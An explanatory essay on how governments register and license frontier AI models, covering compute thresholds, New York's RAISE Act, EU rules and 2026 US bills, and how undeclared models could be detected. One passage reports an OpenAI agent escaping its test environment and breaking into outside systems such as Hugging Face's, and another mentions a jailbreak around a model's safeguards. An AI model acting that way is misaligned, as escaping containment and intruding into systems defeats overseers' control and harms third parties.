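# Unlicensed frontier AI systems: whether the law should treat them as a separate category, and how registries could detect them

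## What registration and licensing of AI models mean

Registration and licensing are two ways for a government to oversee the most powerful AI models. A developer registers by declaring itself or its model to an authority, which records the declaration in an official list called a registry. A developer that needs a license must get permission before it trains, releases or uses the model, and the authority can refuse or later withdraw that permission. These licenses are unrelated to the software licenses under which companies let other people copy their models. The European Union already requires developers to notify it of their largest models, New York will start registering large developers in January 2027, and some members of the US Congress want to require licenses. All of these schemes depend on developers coming forward, so official records can omit models whose developers do not.

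### Training, weights and inference

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training means repeatedly running large amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can often do either job, and the job they are doing at a given moment is called their workload.

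Training a leading model is expensive, but it produces a file of weights that is cheap to copy, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips. The developer can put the file online for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. It can also keep the file and sell access to the model's outputs, or let only its own staff use the model. Outsiders may never learn that such an internal model exists.

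Lawmakers want to track only frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. An early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), defined them as highly capable general models that could have abilities sufficient to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The paper acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a legal text. As a starting point, it suggested looking at models trained with some very large amount of computing, and most laws since then have done roughly that.

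### Why laws count computing

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running at full speed for ten weeks, and 10^26 would take ten times as many chip-weeks. Real training runs need more chips than this because they don't keep every chip at full speed, but newer chips reduce the number needed.

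The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold to require developers to report to the federal government, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that order as revoked. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips for the final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a rental price that they called optimistic.

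Regulating models by the compute used to train them is less direct than regulating dangerous abilities, but compute can be known sooner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so the preamble of the AI Act, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats them as able to know before training ends whether they will cross the compute threshold. It is also hard for developers to stay under the threshold by using less compute, since with a given method that generally produces a weaker model.

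Outsiders can also check compute use. Heim and Koessler note that a company renting out chips can measure how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) is otherwise critical of compute as a yardstick, but grants that it is measurable and that regulators can tie it to physical supply chains.

The objections are mostly that training compute is a poor measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's error in training, lower error tends to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more danger, but each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy. Better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training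 compute. Ansari adds that inference compute can also raise what a model achieves, and that none of the thresholds in his survey counts it. A threshold can also cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's figure dates from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

There is disagreement about which computation should count toward the threshold. California counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% in the cases they knew of and because developers repeat it so often that re-measuring would be a burden. For a model whose main run falls just under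 the threshold, the choice could decide whether its developer has to make a declaration.

These objections seem strong to me when deciding which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler accept most of them and want compute to serve only as an initial filter, followed by tests of the model's abilities.

The weaknesses of a compute threshold matter less for finding undeclared models. A training run above 10^26 operations needs many scarce chips in buildings with a heavy power supply, and people other than the developer make, sell and ship the chips and supply the power. However, a dangerous model below that threshold is outside the law, so finding it would not reveal a violation.

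California's legislators wrote some of this reasoning into their statute. From January 2027, a state department must review the definition of a frontier model every year. It must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### Four degrees of control

The lightest duty is to publish information. California's SB 53 mainly imposes this duty, though it also requires some confidential reports to the state (the text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer must post a report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

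If such a company publishes nothing, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to the large developers, and the statute gives no one the power to halt the model. It also creates no list of developers, so the Attorney General has to find out about the company in some other way.

Notification goes further, because the developer must send the information to an authority. Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the compute threshold or it becomes known that it will. The developer may argue at the same time that its model is an exception.

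If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified it about, it can designate the model and bring it under the rules without the developer's cooperation. This is an advantage over a duty to publish. However, Article 52 specifies no way for the Commission to learn of such models other than alerts from a panel of scientists.

The deadline also depends on when the two weeks begin. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the EU published, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that notice should fall due when a developer commits its resources, before the main training run. They also want clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. Without it, a developer could plausibly argue mid-run that it owed no notice yet.

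Under registration, a developer can work lawfully only while it has a current entry. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a filed statement, and the responsible office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without one. A full year of fines would total $365,000, about half a percent of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of a single training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations, although other penalties may also apply.

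A registry can list models as well as companies. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database in which developers would have to register frontier models before public release. Developers that failed to register would pay a fine set as a percentage of turnover, and business customers would have to check that any model they use is on the list. The customer check is a clever addition because an unregistered developer would lose sales even if the authority never noticed it, but it would not affect models used only internally, since they have no customers.

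McKernon and colleagues deliberately leave licensing out. They explain that standards regulate how people carry out an activity, while a license determines who may carry it out. In 2024, they thought safety testing was too immature for an authority to make that decision well. Anderljung and colleagues had been more open to licensing a year earlier. They treated registration as a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, and licensing as one possible way to make developers comply with safety standards.

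The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill that Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting, is a current example of licensing. According to The News' *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*, a new federal department would license AI laboratories and authorize advanced development, under a threshold it could keep updating. The most serious violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and employees could lose the right to work in the industry for a decade.

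A licensing rule makes it simple for the authority to bring a case against a developer who never applies. The authority only has to show that the law required permission and the developer had none, not that the model is dangerous. A registration rule makes the case against an unregistered developer similarly simple, but under it the authority cannot refuse a developer who files properly.

A power to block a model is different from registration or licensing. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes an October 2026 draft bill by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It would let the government ask a judge to suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. Developers would not need permission first, and the government would have to prove its case each time. Neither this draft nor the licensing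 bill is law. Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any such law uncertain.

### The developer who never files

An authority can impose these penalties, which range from a $1,000 fine to a prison term, only if it knows whom to penalize. A registry can't identify developers who stay off it, because it contains only what developers have declared. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons not to register, since filing takes time and an entry may attract further regulation. If so, stricter regimes probably give developers more reason to hide, which makes detection most important under the strictest laws.

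An unregistered system is a model that a registration rule covers but that nobody has declared, whether because of ignorance, a dispute about the rule or concealment. An unlicensed system is one that somebody develops, releases or operates without a license that the law requires. A model can be both, or neither if it is below the threshold. A registered model can still be unlicensed if the authority has refused it a license.

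Nuclear inspectors check whether states' declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete. The same distinction applies to AI developers' declarations, which are correct if what they state is true and complete if they include everything the developers should have declared.

Checking that a registry is complete is much harder than checking that its declarations are accurate. An inspector who doubts a declaration at least has a company, a model and a number to start from. Erben and colleagues, who discuss both declared and undeclared training runs, suggest comparing an estimate of compute based on the hardware with one based on the model's size. That can expose a false figure, but only if someone has supplied a figure or at least pointed to a model. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, which could reveal an undeclared run because the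 evidence need not come from the owner.

Evidence of that kind could come from several sources. Sellers and shippers know where chips went, and location verification, a technical check that a chip is in or near its declared place, could show whether they stayed there. Data centers could be detected by the power they draw and the land they occupy. A know-your-customer rule could require companies that rent out computing to establish who their customers are and report certain uses. Distributed training, in which a developer trains one model on networked chips in several places, would make the evidence harder to interpret. Employees may know about internal models that no outsider has seen, and a model that people can use might be identifiable from its outputs.

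How much an authority can do with such evidence depends partly on how the law treats the system it finds. The law could treat a missing registry entry as a paperwork offense by the developer, or it could attach consequences to the model itself and to anyone who runs it, hosts it or holds a copy. The two questions are therefore whether the law should treat systems outside the regime as a separate category, and what could detect them.

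## How a model or developer gets onto a registry

Lawmakers setting up a registry must decide what triggers the duty to file, who files and by when, what the filing contains, whether anyone checks it and how much the public can see. Each of these choices can leave models out. New York's registry, which opened for filings in November 2026, lists companies rather than models, and a company with a very large training run but little revenue doesn't have to register.

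### A registry designed from scratch

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that a government can't regulate what it doesn't know about. States have long registered land, companies, doctors, cars and pesticides so that officials and courts know what exists and who is responsible for it. She thinks AI systems needed no register of their own before late 2022, because identifiable businesses built most of them for narrow purposes such as reading scans or scoring loan applications. The newest models, by contrast, are general-purpose, even their makers can't fully explain how they work, and most of the knowledge about them isn't available outside private companies.

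Hadfield first proposed a national registry in July 2023, together with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, and she is one of the authors of the fuller 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues. Under that design, a developer would have to register a model that crosses any one of four thresholds:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model processes);
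- at least 10^12 weights that are active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the model learned mainly from data about a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has been shown to make work in that field easier.

McKernon and colleagues chose these example numbers so that no model released before January 2024 would qualify but the next generation would. Having several thresholds makes it harder for a developer to stay off the registry by using less of one resource. A developer that trained a small model on a huge amount of data might stay under the compute threshold but still cross the data threshold.

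McKernon and colleagues chose public release as the filing date because a developer can't report test results or total compute early on, and because laboratories train many versions that they never release. They considered earlier dates, which have precedents in other industries: US drug companies register a new drug before clinical trials begin, and pesticide makers register before they manufacture anything. McKernon and colleagues also accept that a model can do harm before its release, for example if its developer loses control of it during testing or its weights leak. But under their rule, a developer never has to register a model that it uses only internally. They see oversight during development as a long-term goal that would need much more government capacity.

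The filing would identify the company and give an emergency contact. It would also describe the model: its size, its compute (including any retraining), the amount and origin of its data, the hardware, the security protecting it and the results of any tests. The developer would report only what it already knew and would not have to run particular tests or meet any standard.

Developers often change their models, which makes it hard to say what one registry entry should cover. McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty models that could be called GPT-3. They would let a developer register a family of models, described by its most capable members. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the family's previous best by some margin, such as 20%, in size, compute, data or a specific dangerous ability. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name.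 Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year, and any version released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family.

The 20% margin leaves a loophole if the authority compares each version only with the one before it. A developer could then double a model's size through four successive 19% increases without making a full filing. The two-year limit and the regular updates would eventually catch this, but it would be simpler to measure every increase from the last version that the developer described in full.

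McKernon and colleagues want officials to run the registry themselves, partly to build expertise in government and partly because outsourcing has gone badly elsewhere, citing credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft. The public could look up only whether a given developer had registered a given model. The rest would stay confidential, since details such as the location of hardware could help thieves or saboteurs.

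The design relies more on its customer checks than on its fines to get developers to file. Neither does much to establish that an entry is accurate. McKernon and colleagues describe the stricter US program for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which uses inspections to confirm what laboratories have disclosed.

Developers would not need a license to enter the market under this design, but in her 2026 paper Hadfield would let the authority suspend a registration when serious enough risks come to light. Because businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, suspension could quickly take a model off the market, much as revoking a license would. I think a law that grants this power should state the grounds for suspension. Otherwise the registry could become a licensing regime with unwritten criteria.

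### New York's list of developers

New York has enacted a much more limited version of the idea. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reproduces the amended text, bill A9449. The New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* lists the bill as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. Its registration section, 1428, has the same wording as the one now in the state's code.

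Section 1428 applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test is a recent addition. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the December 2025 text instead covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models.

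The change matters for well-funded start-ups. A new company can raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model far above the compute threshold and still have almost no revenue. Under the final act, such a company must publish a basic report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but it doesn't have to register. The earlier test would have covered it because of its spending.

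Several other groups fall outside the section:

- Governments, because the act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body.
- Accredited colleges and universities in New York, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and the Empire AI consortium.
- Apparently, companies that use a frontier model they didn't train. The definition of a frontier developer requires that the person itself used, or intends to use, computing above the threshold. A large company that buys such a model, or downloads one and adapts it slightly, seems to have no duty to register.

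The act is less clear about when a developer has to file. The ban covers developing, deploying and operating a model, and the definition of a developer includes a person who "intends to use" the necessary computing, which suggests that the duty begins with training. However, the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer halfway through its first such run could argue that it doesn't have a frontier model yet. The first reading seems better to me, because the reference to a person who has "initiated the training" would otherwise have very little effect.

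The filing, called a disclosure statement, mainly identifies the developer and its owners. The developer gives the names it does business under, the addresses of its main office and its New York offices, and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or owned that much in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The section doesn't require the name of any model, its training compute or its test results, although the office that runs the registry can add questions to the form.

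The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Someone who comes across an unfamiliar model could check whether its developer is registered, but not whether the state knows about the model. Developers must renew their statements every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. Training a new model doesn't by itself require a renewal, because the statements don't list individual models.

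The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, receives the statements. The office is new, and its first full-time hire was announced only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Registered developers share its costs. The office can penalize false statements after a hearing, but the act sets out no routine for checking statements or finding companies that haven't filed.

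National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording their assumptions about compute, their revenue, their connections to New York and any exceptions that apply. The advice is sensible, and it shows that the company is the first to decide whether the law covers it.

On top of the daily fine, an unregistered developer owes the share of the office's costs that it failed to pay. A full year of fines comes to $365,000, about 0.07% of $500 million, the smallest revenue that the section covers. McKernon and colleagues prefer fines based on turnover and cite the EU's data protection law, which allows up to 4%. At the same revenue, that would be up to $20 million, about 55 times as much as a year of daily fines.

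The Attorney General can separately sue a large developer for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making false statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company hiding from the registry would probably omit several required documents at once, arguably including the disclosure statement, so the fines could add up. Still, the act contains no express power to stop an unregistered developer from running its model. Unless the state can use some other law, a developer could keep operating without a statement and pay the daily penalty.

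Only large frontier developers have a duty to file, but the penalty clause applies a daily fine to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. This could be read to cover a company that merely hosts an unregistered developer's model. A narrower reading is more natural, because the clause refers to a filing "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

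The registration portal opened on November 10, 2026, and developers have until January 1, 2027, to register. The state can act against companies that don't register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), but both that article and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* report that a spokesperson did not explain how. National Law Review reports that, a week after the portal opened, the Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI law. The unit could pursue an unregistered company once someone has identified it, but officials haven't said who will look for such companies.

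### How other governments' rules compare

The main schemes differ in what they list and in what triggers a filing.

| Scheme | What the developer declares | Trigger | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Each model or family | Any of four thresholds | Before public release |
| New York | The company | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in revenue | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state |
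| European Union | Each model | Over 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that the model will |
| China | Each algorithm | Generating new content, or being able to influence public opinion or mobilize people | Within ten days of publication |
| California | No registration; the developer publishes a report | Over 10^26 FLOP | Before or at release |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Each model | Over 10^26 FLOP, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | During or before training |

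California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same thresholds for compute and revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A large developer that already complies in California therefore has little extra work to do before registering in New York. If it doesn't register, the work of filing is probably not the reason. It seems more plausible that the company wants to avoid attention or believes the law doesn't apply.

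Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission can designate a model without being notified of it, so the list can include a model whose developer never came forward. In New York, section 1428 defines the list as the developers who have filed, so if DIGIT discovered an unregistered developer, it could fine the company but couldn't add it to the list on its own.

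The EU also has a separate register for AI systems used in sensitive areas such as education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory. Registration depends on a system's use, so an entry may reveal little about the underlying model.

China's registration rules depend on a system's influence over the public rather than its computing power. Providers submit their name, the field in which they use the algorithm and a self-assessment. McKernon and colleagues trace the registry to provisions announced in 2021, which the government expanded in 2022 and 2023, and think its main purpose is to manage the effects of generative AI on public opinion. This trigger can cover a small chatbot that every compute threshold would miss, but it is poorly suited to finding a very large model that a company uses only internally, because that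 model has no public audience. Hadfield also mentions a 2024 Chinese draft security standard that would go well beyond registration by requiring a model to correctly answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank.

The 2023 US executive order came closest to requiring that a government be told about models before they existed. Developers had to report ongoing and planned training, who owned the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, including plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought this schedule too burdensome and preferred updates twice a year.

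No existing model met the order's general threshold when they wrote, and the Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025. Reports of planned training runs would have helped officials find undeclared models, because an official who saw signs of a large run could have compared them with the plans on file. New York's statement contains nothing that would allow such a comparison.

### Where self-declaration breaks down

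All of these compute thresholds depend on a number that the developer calculates. New York and California both add the compute used for the developer's later material modifications to that of the original run. A developer might release a model after a main run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold. If it used another 6 × 10^24 on updates over the following year, the total would reach 1.01 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model, though outsiders may have noticed only a routine update.

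A developer has to keep a running total to notice this, and a dishonest one could leave some work out of the count or decide that a modification wasn't "material". Legally, dividing a run among related companies shouldn't help, because the act's definition of a person includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert. But DIGIT can hardly apply that rule unless it knows the companies are working together.

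Frequent changes cause a related problem. New York requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but it leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. This approach uses the developer's knowledge of its own model and avoids a fixed rule that could soon be out of date, but two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. The numerical margin that McKernon and colleagues propose is cruder, but an official could apply it to every company in the same way.

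Compute thresholds also become a less reliable guide to a model's ability as training methods improve. How much less reliable depends heavily on the pace of improvement. For example, if the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every two years, then in four years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP by using 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below New York's threshold but still above the EU's. If it halves every year, the figure falls to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both.

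McKernon and colleagues expect this problem and want governments to keep revising the criteria, eventually using tests of ability alongside the thresholds or instead of them. Hadfield is less troubled by it, because she doesn't think the threshold should mark the point where danger begins. Her 2023 proposal set the threshold just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government had no knowledge of models past that point, and she expected the threshold to change.

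I think a single compute threshold can't serve both purposes. A registry meant to show officials the newest and largest models should raise its threshold as those models grow, or the list will fill up with ordinary ones. A registry meant to track every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower its threshold, because smaller and smaller training runs can produce that ability. The 2024 design partly avoids this conflict by using a much lower threshold for dangerous fields, but that only helps if officials can tell what a model was trained on or what it can do.

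New York's statute sets one fixed number. From January 2028, DIGIT must issue a yearly report, which can recommend changes to the act, but changing the definition would presumably take new legislation.

The final act also dropped a provision on models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a frontier model or its outputs to train a smaller model with similar abilities. The December 2025 text covered these models if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final definition covers them only if their training exceeds 10^26 FLOP. A company whose only powerful model is a distilled one below that threshold can therefore operate it in New York without registering, even if the model performs about as well as one whose developer must register.

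## Licensing regimes in use and proposed

No US statute requires a license to train or release a frontier model, but in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to delay the wide release of another. By December, members of Congress had drafted several bills that would put similar powers into law, including one that would create a full licensing regime. The bills do much less about developers who never seek permission than about those who do.

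### The parts of a license

A licensing law has to settle which act needs permission, what an applicant must show, who decides, what conditions come with the permission and when the authority can withdraw it.

Whether a regime licenses training, release or use matters most for undeclared systems. If training needs a license, a developer breaks the law as soon as it starts an unlicensed run, and officials can step in before there is a model to steal or misuse. But they have to judge the developer's plans and security, because they have no model to test. If only release needs a license, officials can test the finished model, but a developer may train it and use it internally without a license. A license for use would also cover businesses that run somebody else's model, so there would be many more applicants.

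A law can also license the company, as governments do with banks. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed this in a framework for a bill she has not yet introduced. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Companies would have to seek approval again every ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate approval before release. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it leaves open who would be operating without a charter.

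The test for a license can be a published standard or a judgment by officials. A developer can check its own model against a standard, and a court can check whether officials applied it fairly. Officials who use their own judgment can consider dangers that the writers of a standard did not foresee, but they also have more room for favoritism.

The authority needs enough staff to run the test. Commenting on one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement is only as effective as the testing agency's capacity allows. That agency is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. However, a small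 agency busy testing declared models would have few people left to look for undeclared ones.

After granting a license, an authority might require inspectors on site or limit who can use the model, and it can revoke the license if the holder breaks these terms. Revocation works well when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off, but badly for an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep running them.

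If the authority can only block models, developers don't have to wait for permission, and officials can't object to a model they don't know about.

### The case for licensing in 2023

OpenAI openly favored licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That year, Anderljung and colleagues set out the argument for licensing frontier models in detail. They thought these models were hard to regulate for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, sometimes only after release. Developers don't know how to reliably prevent a released model from causing harm. And models can spread quickly, through open release or theft, to people who will ignore any safeguards.

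These problems make it risky to wait for harm and then punish the developer. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered requiring a license to release a model, which a developer would get by showing compliance with safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. They thought a release license might not be enough for the most dangerous models and that a development license could complement it. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers often use new models internally first, which blurs the line between development and deployment.

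They supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and thought that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also worried about regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the agency meant to control them.

Events in July 2026 support the argument for looking at development as well as release. During an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two models involved was an internal prototype. A license needed only for release would not have covered it. The incident doesn't show that a development license would have prevented the break-in, since that would depend on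 whether officials had asked about the test environment.

### How the government came to approve releases

The federal government began reviewing releases after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to submit their most advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). He also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for identifying and assessing the models the order covered.

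The review was voluntary, and the order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. According to the company's account in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the directive covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers.

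An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks.

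Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the directive's legal basis, and the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech sued. At the end of June, less than three weeks after issuing the directive, the Commerce Department rescinded it, so Anthropic could restore access. But the department said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to Lau and colleagues.

OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and shared their identities with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

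Adam Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute. Officials set the standards and decided who could have early access and when a company could release its model. He suggests that other developers, having seen what happened to Anthropic, could hardly treat a government request as optional. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to a president holding this power without published rules, court review or limits set by Congress. Transformer, a news publication about AI, similarly thought a licensing regime might be necessary but called this one arbitrary because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds for danger.

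The administration's formal answer is the clause in the order. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump has also repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation and prefers voluntary commitments. The clause is a narrow defense, though, because it limits what one section of the order authorizes, while the Commerce Department relied on export law, a separate power. The administration can therefore truthfully say that the order created no license, and Conner can still be right about how developers experienced the government's actions as a whole.

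The summer's arrangements had most of the parts of a license: an authority, an act (release), conditions such as the limited preview, and a means of withdrawal. However, they had no published test. The White House shared a draft framework with the leading laboratories in July and reportedly finalized it in early August without making it public. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) states that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. A new developer outside this small group could not know what officials expected of it. Officials also could not accuse it of operating an unlicensed system, because no law required a license. For the same reason, Fable 5 was never an unlicensed system, even though Anthropic released it against officials' wishes.

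Each of these steps also involved a model whose developer the government already knew. Anthropic had announced Mythos, and OpenAI had briefed officials before its launch. Amazon apparently reported the jailbreak, which it could do only because people outside Anthropic could use the model. The Commerce Department had to have a company to address its directive to, and the voluntary review depended on developers submitting something. The government would not have sent a directive or a request to a developer that had quietly trained a comparable model.

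### The bills of 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so New York's RAISE Act could still apply where it is stricter.

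Senator Adam Schiff's licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent verification organizations carrying out the evaluations. Schiff argues for federal oversight because companies can't be expected to restrain themselves while competitors race ahead. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), he also called for a law putting independent monitors inside all AI companies, rather than only those that volunteer.

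Hashim and colleagues describe an approval that comes before release. On that reading, a laboratory could train a model and use it for its own research without approval.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would start earlier, with government evaluators working inside AI companies and testing models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Jacobs also promises civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

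Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills but object to its timetable. The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In the meantime, the government could halt a dangerous model but would have no new testing program for identifying one.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July. The original bill relied on transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It targeted catastrophic risks. The July text, in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defined these as material risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more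 than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill let developers decide whether to release a seriously dangerous model.

Trahan's revised version would let the government block such a model but still sets no binding federal safety standards. It also adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

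The July bill based its coverage partly on how much a company invests in AI research and development. In a statement published by the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a supporter praised this test for sparing smaller companies. But the test makes undeclared developers harder to find, because a private company's research budget may appear only in its own accounts, whereas chip sellers and power companies can see signs of a large training run.

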